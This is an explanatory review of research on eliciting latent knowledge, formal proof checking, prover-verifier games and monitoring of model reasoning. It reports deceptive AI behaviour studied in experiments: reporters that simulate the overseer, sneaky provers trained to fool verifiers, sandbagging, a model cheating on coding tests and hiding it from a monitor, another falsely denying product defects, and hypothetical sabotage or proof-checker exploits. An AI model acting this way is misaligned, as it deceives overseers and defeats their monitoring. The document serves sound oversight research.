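*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond by choosing among long sequences of actions. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after each sequence, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. In some of those sequences, a thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a fake picture of it. To predict that picture, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere, but the people see only a diamond that looks safe.

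One solution is to train a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A probe is a simple reporter. People can train it on situations they understand, such as clumsy thefts, and hope that its answers also match what the predictor has computed about the sophisticated ones.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. If people label every training case correctly, the two give the same answers and so have the same loss. They differ only where people would be mistaken, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases.

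The same thing can happen with prime numbers. Suppose an overseer tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors, and calls a number prime if none of them divides it. This method is always right for numbers from 11 to 120, so the overseer trains a probe on its labels for those numbers. A probe that detects primes and a probe that detects numbers with no factor up to 7 fit these labels equally well, but the first classifies 3,599 as composite and the second classifies it as prime.

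*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general version of this for training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour and do not favour any agent over others that perform equally well in training. Such a method may produce an agent that simulates its evaluator, even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Training a linear probe does favour some solutions, because the probe can learn only what the activations already represent in a simple form. If a model represents "prime" in this way but not "no factor up to 7", the probe will learn the right concept. Most proposed solutions try to find a training method that favours the direct translator.

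The Alignment Research Center published the vault problem and later ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening in the vault. When a hacked camera makes a stolen diamond look safe, a human simulator has to give the same answer as it would for a safe diamond, while a direct translator can tell the two cases apart. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant fact about the vault.

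### Random and systematic mistakes

The labels an overseer gives to hard questions will contain mistakes, and their effect depends on whether a probe can learn to predict them. Let p be the probability that the correct label is 1, given the activations. If the overseer flips each label at random with probability e, the expected label is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

For any e below one half, this probability rises with p and equals 0.5 exactly when p does. With e = 0.2, a p of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a p of 0.3 becomes 0.38. Both move towards 0.5, but they stay in the same order and on the same side of it. With enough data, a probe flexible enough to fit p will therefore classify answers the same way as one trained on correct labels. The main drawback is that it needs more data, by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is about 3 for an error rate of 20 percent and 25 for 40 percent.

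Unlike random mistakes, systematic ones make training favour a probe that copies the overseer over one that reads the truth. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, no probe can predict them, so none can be expected to do better on new data than the truthful probe, which agrees with about 800 labels. If the mistakes all come from a rule, such as trying no divisor above 7, a probe that learns the rule agrees with all 1,000. Its average cross-entropy can get close to zero, while the truthful probe's can fall only to about 0.50.

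Real overseers probably make both kinds of mistake, and more of them on hard questions. The formula still applies to one recognizable kind of question at a time, if e is the error rate for that kind. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, and the overseer mislabels 90 percent of those and 2.5 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is only 20 percent, but a hard question with a p of 0.9 has an expected label of 0.18. The best-fitting probe will be right about the easy questions but wrong about the hard ones, which are the ones the overseer needed help with.

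*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a stronger theorem for this case. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. But real training can turn out better. In the weak-to-strong experiments, student models usually outperformed the supervisors that labelled their data, perhaps because the supervisors' mistakes were harder to learn than the task.

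### Consistency instead of labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), makes two copies of each question, adds "Yes" to one and "No" to the other, and records the activations at the end of each copy. To keep the probe from simply detecting the last word, it then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

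CCS then trains a linear probe that gives each copy a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". It minimizes the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes uncertainty. For "Is 3,599 prime?", a probe that gives p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gave 0.5 to both, the first term would be zero but the second would be 0.25. The probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, or 0.15 here.

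Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but its CCS probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations apparently still held correct answers that the model no longer gave. Most of the other models were not misled, so this result depends largely on one model.

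CCS sorts questions into two groups without indicating which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues assigned "Yes" to whichever group gave the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used labels. An overseer might need only a few labels to make the same choice.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the digit 9. A probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the digit is present, and the reverse when it is absent, has zero loss because the two values always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. A perfect probe for truth also has zero loss, so which probe training finds depends on which property stands out in the activations.

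The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50 percent, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, much as a human simulator would. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result.

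CCS made similar predictions to a much simpler method, which takes the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. This suggests that the consistency requirement probably contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix that groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately, so that a feature like Alice's opinion stands out less.

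### Training on questions the overseer can check

An overseer whose systematic mistakes are confined to hard questions can leave those questions out of the probe's training data. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe trained this way still works on the hard questions. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 37 + 15 = 52.

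The probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained on Bob's labels had an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions reached 0.87 on her hard ones. The best probe trained on only the easy questions reached 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two figures. It closed 81 percent of the gap for addition and 88 percent for multiplication, but only 49 percent for subtraction.

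The model's answers to Alice's questions are always correct, so a probe's accuracy on them can't show whether it tracks the correct answer or whatever the model will answer. On Bob's questions, probes on middle layers tended to keep reporting the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's false answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as at its best layer. An overseer can apply this rule without labels for any hard question.

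CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because they can train on questions nobody can label, but here adding those questions made CCS perform worse.

A warning that an answer is unreliable may also be enough for an overseer. Mallen and colleagues modelled how probe scores at every layer normally vary on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the scores were on new questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without using any examples of false answers. The detector may have been responding partly to the name "Bob", but probably not only to that, because its AUROC was lower on the datasets where the name barely changed the model's answers.

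These results are encouraging, but they cover only a narrow kind of difficulty. Hard addition problems had larger numbers than easy ones but the same number of operations, and the models answered without writing any reasoning. The models had also learned each mistake through fine-tuning on correct and false answers side by side, which may have made the two unusually easy to separate.

### Labels that the model supplies

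A more recent approach has the model label the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. The score of a set is

α × Σ log P(label i | question i, all other labels) − number of contradictions

If the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, each based on the other labels, the logarithms sum to −0.43. For a less coherent set with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, they sum to −1.71. Giving every question the same label would also make the labels very predictable, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same problem. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

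The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise, it may still keep the change, but is less likely to do so if the drop is large or the search is further along.

Models fine-tuned on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and at spotting common misconceptions. People are weak at deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60 percent of the time, while ICM was right 80 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics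 and coding.

ICM works only if the concept stands out to the model. When the "better" of two poems was secretly the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why ICM and related methods work. In this account, coherent labels are those a pretrained model can describe most briefly, and pretraining on a huge amount of data makes brevity a good guide when labels are scarce. But an overseer's mistakes can be coherent too. If someone labels 3,599 and 3,601 "prime" and 3,603 "composite" because only the last has a prime factor of 7 or less, the labels follow a simple rule and contain no contradictions, even though 3,599 and 3,601 are also composite.

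In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind under less favourable conditions. The methods included CCS, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. None was reliable across all the tests.

| Condition | Result |
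|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions at random | Accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points |
| Political statements, with a prompt that asks whether they are factually correct | Nearly all methods tracked political leaning more closely than truth |
| Training data with 99 or 100 percent harmless computer commands, test data with malicious ones | AUROC of 0.75 or less, except for the easy-to-hard probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.87 |
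| Mathematics mixed with political opinions that have no correct answer | Methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics |

The easy-to-hard probe's score of 0.87 is surprising because it learned only from comparisons of numbers, but on an 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and combining labelled easy data with unlabelled hard data. Both helped in some cases but did not solve the problem. Applying the Cluster-norm repair to some of the tests did not change their conclusions.

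A lopsided training set is a likely problem for computed judgments. An overseer can check "composite" much more easily than "prime", so if it trains the probe only on confirmed labels, nearly all of them may be "composite". A failure would also be hard to notice because, as Canavan and colleagues point out, people need these methods most where they have no correct answers to test them on.

### From recalled facts to computed conclusions

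Labels are easiest to get for facts that everyone knows. An overseer could train a truth probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" and apply it to a model's computed judgments. This can work only if the model's activations represent truth in a similar way for known facts and computed judgments.

The evidence is mixed on whether a probe trained on one kind of task works on another. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts also worked on statements that joined two facts with "and" or "or". But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on all tasks but one and tested them on the one left out, and performance dropped substantially in every domain. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared the directions that separate right from wrong answers on three sets of questions, in five models with 1 to 8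 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, never exceeded 0.31 and was mostly below 0.17.

Two directions with a low cosine can still share a component. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so even 0.1 is well above chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that general and task-specific truth directions both exist, which would explain why some probes transfer widely and others fail completely. It also finds that a version of cosine similarity that accounts for how the activations vary predicts transfer almost perfectly.

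In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing probes on judgments a model computes. They trained linear probes on statements that take different numbers of steps to check, such as "The city of Paris is in France", "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" (followed by a list of five cities), and "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". The probes read the last token of each statement in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Some results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model follow.

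| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sums | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting in lists of two cities | Counting in lists of five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting in lists of five cities | Counting in lists of five cities | 0.82 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | below 0.65 |
| Three-step sums, with a prompt asking if they are correct | Three-step sums, with the same prompt | 0.59 |

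A probe trained on simple facts also did much worse on lists of five cities than on other simple facts. With only two cities, the model can check each one separately, so it probably doesn't need to count.

The failures seem to have two different causes. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on correct labels reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, and the probe trained on shorter lists had learned the wrong direction. On three-step sums, even a probe trained on correct labels from the same task reached only 0.59. The model may not have worked out the answer by the last token, in which case no probe could have read it there. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer the questions themselves, and they note that longer statements might also be harder to read for reasons unrelated to the number of steps.

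Together with the results on quirky models, this suggests that a probe can transfer from easy to hard questions when both need the same kind of computation, but often does not when the hard ones need more steps. An overseer who can check only short calculations would need the probe to transfer to questions with more steps.

Written reasoning could make it easier for a truth probe trained on recalled facts to work on a model's conclusions. Once a model has written "59 × 61 = 3,599", it needs only one more step to conclude that 3,599 is composite, and one-step sums share a truth direction with simple facts. But there seems to be no published test of such a probe on conclusions that a model reaches in a transcript. The closest evidence is that the correctness probes of Zhang, Chen and colleagues transferred poorly from mathematics to logic puzzles, even though they were trained on correct labels.

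*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also trained probes on correct labels, in this case for single steps of reasoning. Its best probes classified steps as correct or incorrect with up to 85 percent accuracy. The datasets contained only correct steps, so the researchers had to add wrong ones, and the probes may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. Still, the result suggests that a lack of labels is a bigger obstacle than a lack of information in the model's activations, at least for grade-school problems.

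### Conclusions that don't exist yet, and sincere mistakes

An overseer also has to decide which tokens to train on. A model that tests 3,599 against one prime after another has no conclusion at the start of its transcript, so a probe trained on early tokens can reduce its loss only by using other signals, such as how difficult the question looks. A weak overseer may well rely on the same signals when it guesses, so training on early tokens could push the probe towards the overseer's judgment. It would be safer to train on activations from after the model has settled on an answer, a point that the attention probe from Scalena and colleagues can detect.

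Even a perfect direct translator would report only what the model has concluded. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent is honest exactly when it is truthful, but the proof assumes that agents always make the best possible use of what they know. Such an agent would never leave a calculation unfinished. A real model can fail to factor 3,599 even though it has the information it needs.

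What the model has already written can also affect the probe. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Schouten and colleagues that a premise placed before a statement can change how a truth probe rates it. Every line of a transcript is a premise for the lines after it. If a model stops testing primes at 53 and writes that no prime up to the square root divides 3,599, a truth probe may rate "3,599 is prime" as true with high confidence. That rating would accurately reflect the model's mistaken judgment.

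## How can a weak overseer check reasoning it could not have produced?

A weak overseer can check a conclusion it could not have reached itself if the model supplies an argument whose steps are each simple enough to check. In mathematics, a computer can check the steps, even for a proof that nobody yet fully understands. Most other subjects have no such tool, and anyone who checks a long argument step by step will probably make a mistake somewhere.

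### Reading and checking

An overseer can use a transcript to learn what the model thinks or to check whether the conclusion follows. Learning what the model thinks requires a faithful transcript, and the experiments with planted hints show that transcripts often leave out what swayed the answer. An overseer can still check whether the conclusion follows when the transcript is unfaithful. For example, 59 × 61 = 3,599 proves that 3,599 is composite whether the model found the factors by division, remembered them or copied them from an answer key.

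A faithful transcript can also lead to a false conclusion. For example, a model testing whether a number is prime might record its divisions correctly but stop too early, at 53, and answer "prime".

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, similarly distinguish explanations, which describe how the model reasoned, right or wrong, from legible solutions, which let someone verify the answer regardless of how the model found it. They argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

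That is true of questions about the world, but an overseer may also have questions about the model, such as whether it is trying to sabotage a project. A valid argument about something else doesn't answer them. For instance, a model could correctly prove that its program sorts every list, but the proof wouldn't show whether the program also secretly sends the lists to an outside server.

### Proofs that a computer can check

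A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one against the basic rules of logic. An overseer can therefore accept the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean, the most popular proof-checking system among mathematicians, and its library Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems. Lean can also check primes like 3,607 by doing the seventeen divisions that the overseer would otherwise have to repeat.

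Formal proofs used to take people years to write. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At that speed, an overseer can reasonably ask a model for a formal proof along with its answer.

A striking example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

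The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers by different programmers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of those checkers took only about 28 minutes. It also lists the axioms behind the proof, which are just Lean's three standard ones, so the code cannot simply assume its conclusion.

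The people who ran these checks did not need to understand the proof, and mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could explain why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides a guide for human readers along with machine checks. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

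A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but responded to the problem with con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

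### What the formal statement leaves to the overseer

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but the overseer still has to check that the statement means what it should. If a model defines "prime" as "having no prime factor up to 7", it can give a valid formal proof that 3,599 (59 × 61) is "prime", and Lean will accept it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a subtler example. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. The claim looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, but a slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

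The overseer had little to do for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added a formal statement of it to Mathlib before any proof existed, so the statement was independent of the model that proved it.

Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, would take more than 10,000 extra lines of formal code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A weak overseer might have to rely on experts to check such definitions, or on the indirect evidence that wrong definitions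 would probably have made the proof fail.

An overseer also has to check that the code proves the main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

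### Checking one step at a time

Most arguments have no formal version. Nobody can yet state in Lean that a contract is fair or that a patient needs surgery, so a person or a model has to judge the steps as written. Mistakes can escape notice even in mathematics, where a sign error has led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which had Lean code.

The usual approach is to divide the argument into steps and judge each one. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes this as running a verifier on every prefix, meaning the argument up to and including a given step, so that it judges each step in context. For example, if a model writes "no prime up to the square root divides 3,599", an overseer who sees the earlier lines can notice that the list of primes ends at 53 and omits 59, while one who sees only that line may have to redo every division.

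Errors in checking accumulate over a long argument. If a checker is right about each step with probability p and its errors are independent, it is right about all L steps with probability

p^L

If the checker is 98 percent accurate on each step, it judges all 50 steps of an argument correctly only 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To do so 90 percent of the time, it would need to be about 99.8 percent accurate on each step.

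Suppose the overseer accepts an argument only if every step passes. It then accepts 36 percent of valid 50-step arguments. It accepts only 0.7 percent of 50-step arguments with one wrong step, because it has to miss that step, which happens 2 percent of the time, and also pass the other 49. Its main error is therefore rejecting valid arguments. If half of all arguments are valid, 39 percent of the ones it rejects are valid.

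If errors were independent, taking the majority of three judgments on each step would raise the chance of getting all 50 steps right from 36 to 94 percent. But a checker that misunderstands a step once will probably misunderstand it again. Real mistakes are also likely to cluster in the hardest arguments. More than 36 percent of arguments would then be checked without error, but the errors would be concentrated where the overseer most needs help.

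Developers have also used step grading to train models. Lightman and colleagues paid for human judgments of individual steps to train models in mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues, who cite this work, describe such supervision as expensive. It can also conflict with using transcripts for monitoring, because the model may learn to write for the grader. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry group of AI companies, acknowledges that step grading might improve safety but make transcripts less useful for monitoring, and leaves open which effect matters more.

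### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train the model to write solutions that a weak checker can check, instead of improving the checker. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics problems with models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated as probably correct, but they had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The researchers alternated between training the verifier on both kinds of solutions and training the prover against the improved verifier.

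The goal was a system that is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. Real models can only approximate both properties, and the experiment tested soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one. A more capable model might still produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

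As training went on, people with limited time to check the solutions judged the helpful prover's more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The improvement suggests that a small model can stand in for a human reader during training, but the decline shows that the same process also produces a model that is better at deceiving people.

Models trained in this way solved fewer problems. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that accuracy in the original experiment was 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

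Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator then rewrites its solution in a form a small verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and on test problems it did so 99.8 percent of the time.

| Model, based on Llama 2 7B | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
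|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both, as in the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separate models. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its low score. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, though they observed that the translations became shorter and more structured.

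A translator's text describes how to verify the answer rather than how the solver found it, so it is unfaithful by design. This could be an advantage, because a developer could grade the translation as strictly as they like without grading the solver's transcript, which would remain available to read. But both methods, like probes for correctness, need training problems with known answers.

### How much a weak monitor can learn by reading

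When an overseer wants to know what a model did rather than whether it was right, the relevant measure is monitorability. OpenAI published 13 evaluations of it in December 2025, covering 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can find evidence in the transcript that the change affected the model's behaviour.
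- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can measure directly, such as cheating on a coding test, and ask the monitor to predict it.

The score is g-mean², which Ivanova and colleagues also used. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the cheating and clears 80 percent of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25.

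For interventions, the true positive rate is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a particular response would have been without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the monitor's target is therefore counterfactual. Researchers can only estimate how many responses the hint changed. Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 6 of 30 responses without the hint and in 21 of 30 with it. The rates are p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.7, so the effect is 0.5. The share of hinted answers that the hint caused is

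(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.5 / 0.7 = 71 percent

This assumes that the hint never turns the model away from that option. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same ratio in the score and found that chance could distort it. When a hint has no effect, p₁ still comes out above p₀ by chance about half the time. The original method kept those cases and penalized the monitor for failing to find an influence that didn't exist. The revised method uses 18 of the 30 responses in each group to decide whether there is a real effect and the other 12 to calculate the score.

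The correction changed one conclusion, that monitors seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) during a large training run. Under the new method, too few valid cases remained late in training to report a score. The apparent decline was noise from a model that had largely stopped sandbagging in the test.

OpenAI found that transcripts became easier to monitor as models reasoned for longer. Harder tasks tend to need longer transcripts, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found consistently lower monitorability on them. These are also the tasks where an overseer is most likely to be weak.

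A weak monitor can partly compensate for its weakness by reasoning for longer. OpenAI tested monitors of different sizes on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger monitors generally did better, but reasoning monitors of any size improved when they reasoned for longer. This helped more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning transcript than when it saw only the model's actions and answers.

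Follow-up questions also improved monitorability. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a question, such as whether it had used the hint, and gave the monitor the new transcript as well. The gain was largest for models that had reasoned only briefly, and asking repeatedly increased it. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it, so the reasoning evidently contained useful information that the reply left out. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

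Some of these results are lower for later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline holds across most output lengths. Longer transcripts therefore may not make up for the decline.

A transcript can be useful without containing every step. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor with that knowledge can still follow the transcript. A weak overseer shares less knowledge with the model, so it may be unable to fill in a step that seems too obvious for the model to write down.

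### Training transcripts to be more informative

A monitor cannot find what the transcript does not contain. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore trained models to write transcripts that reveal more about the output that follows. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much the transcript reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt, the model writes n transcripts z and outputs o, and each pair earns

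reward(i) = (1 / length of o(i)) × [log P(o(i) | z(i)) − log(average over k of P(o(i) | z(k)))]

The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own transcript than after the others. These probabilities also depend on the prompt.

Suppose a model writes two transcripts about 3,599. One gives the factors and ends in the answer "composite". The model gives that answer a probability of 90 percent after this transcript and 10 percent after the other. The average is 50 percent, so with a one-token answer the first transcript's reward is log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. If both transcripts contained only "let me check this carefully" and left "composite" at 50 percent, the reward would be log(1) = 0.

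The other informative transcript could stop at 53 and make "prime" 90 percent likely. It would also earn 0.59, even though its conclusion is false. This training therefore helps an overseer read a transcript but doesn't directly make the argument valid.

Anwar and colleagues added two safeguards. They capped the rewards within each group so that training would concentrate on the least informative transcripts. They also penalized the model for changing which outputs follow a given transcript, because it could otherwise earn reward by inventing a private code, such as writing "apple" whenever it was about to answer "composite". The method needs no labels and no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model how to satisfy a particular monitor.

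They first tried to repair three models that earlier training had left with less informative transcripts. In GPT-OSS-120B, training for shorter reasoning had lowered scores for completeness and legibility. The new training recovered 56 percent of that loss on graduate-level science questions, but only 24 percent on competition mathematics.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it from a monitor. The repair reduced cheating from 86 to 27 percent of attempts and raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1 to 37 percent, so the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. These averages give a g-mean² of about 0.01 before the repair and 0.36 after it, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. Longer transcripts don't explain the gain, because a model rewarded only for length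 wrote about as much and the monitor caught just 4 percent of its cheating.

The method worked best on another version of GPT-OSS-120B, which had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers. Its false denials fell from 56 to 25 percent, and the monitor caught 93 percent of those that remained, up from 40 percent before. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates the results across the three models.

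Anwar and colleagues also applied the training to a model that nobody had deliberately degraded, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the task, which comes from Chan and colleagues, a monitor or a probe predicts from part of a transcript whether the model's response to a harmful request will be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe responses, for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen monitor and a linear probe. Guessing would score 50 percent.

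| Requests | Monitor before | Monitor after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongReject | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

Both channels and a smaller monitor, GPT-4.1-nano, improved on all three sets. The probe stayed ahead of the Qwen monitor, but by less than before. The transcripts became slightly shorter, so length cannot explain these gains either.

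On StrongReject, however, the F1 score for whichever class was harder to predict fell for both the Qwen monitor and the probe. The share of unsafe responses had also fallen, from 31 to 22 percent. F1 tends to fall as a class becomes rarer, so the lower scores may not mean that either method got worse at recognizing unsafe responses.

The gains on harmful requests seem to come from greater consistency between the reasoning and the response. Before training, the model often misled the monitor by writing a plan to comply and then giving a safe answer, and it did this less often after training. But cutting the transcript short changed the outcome no more than it had before training, so the training doesn't seem to have made the model depend more on its written reasoning.

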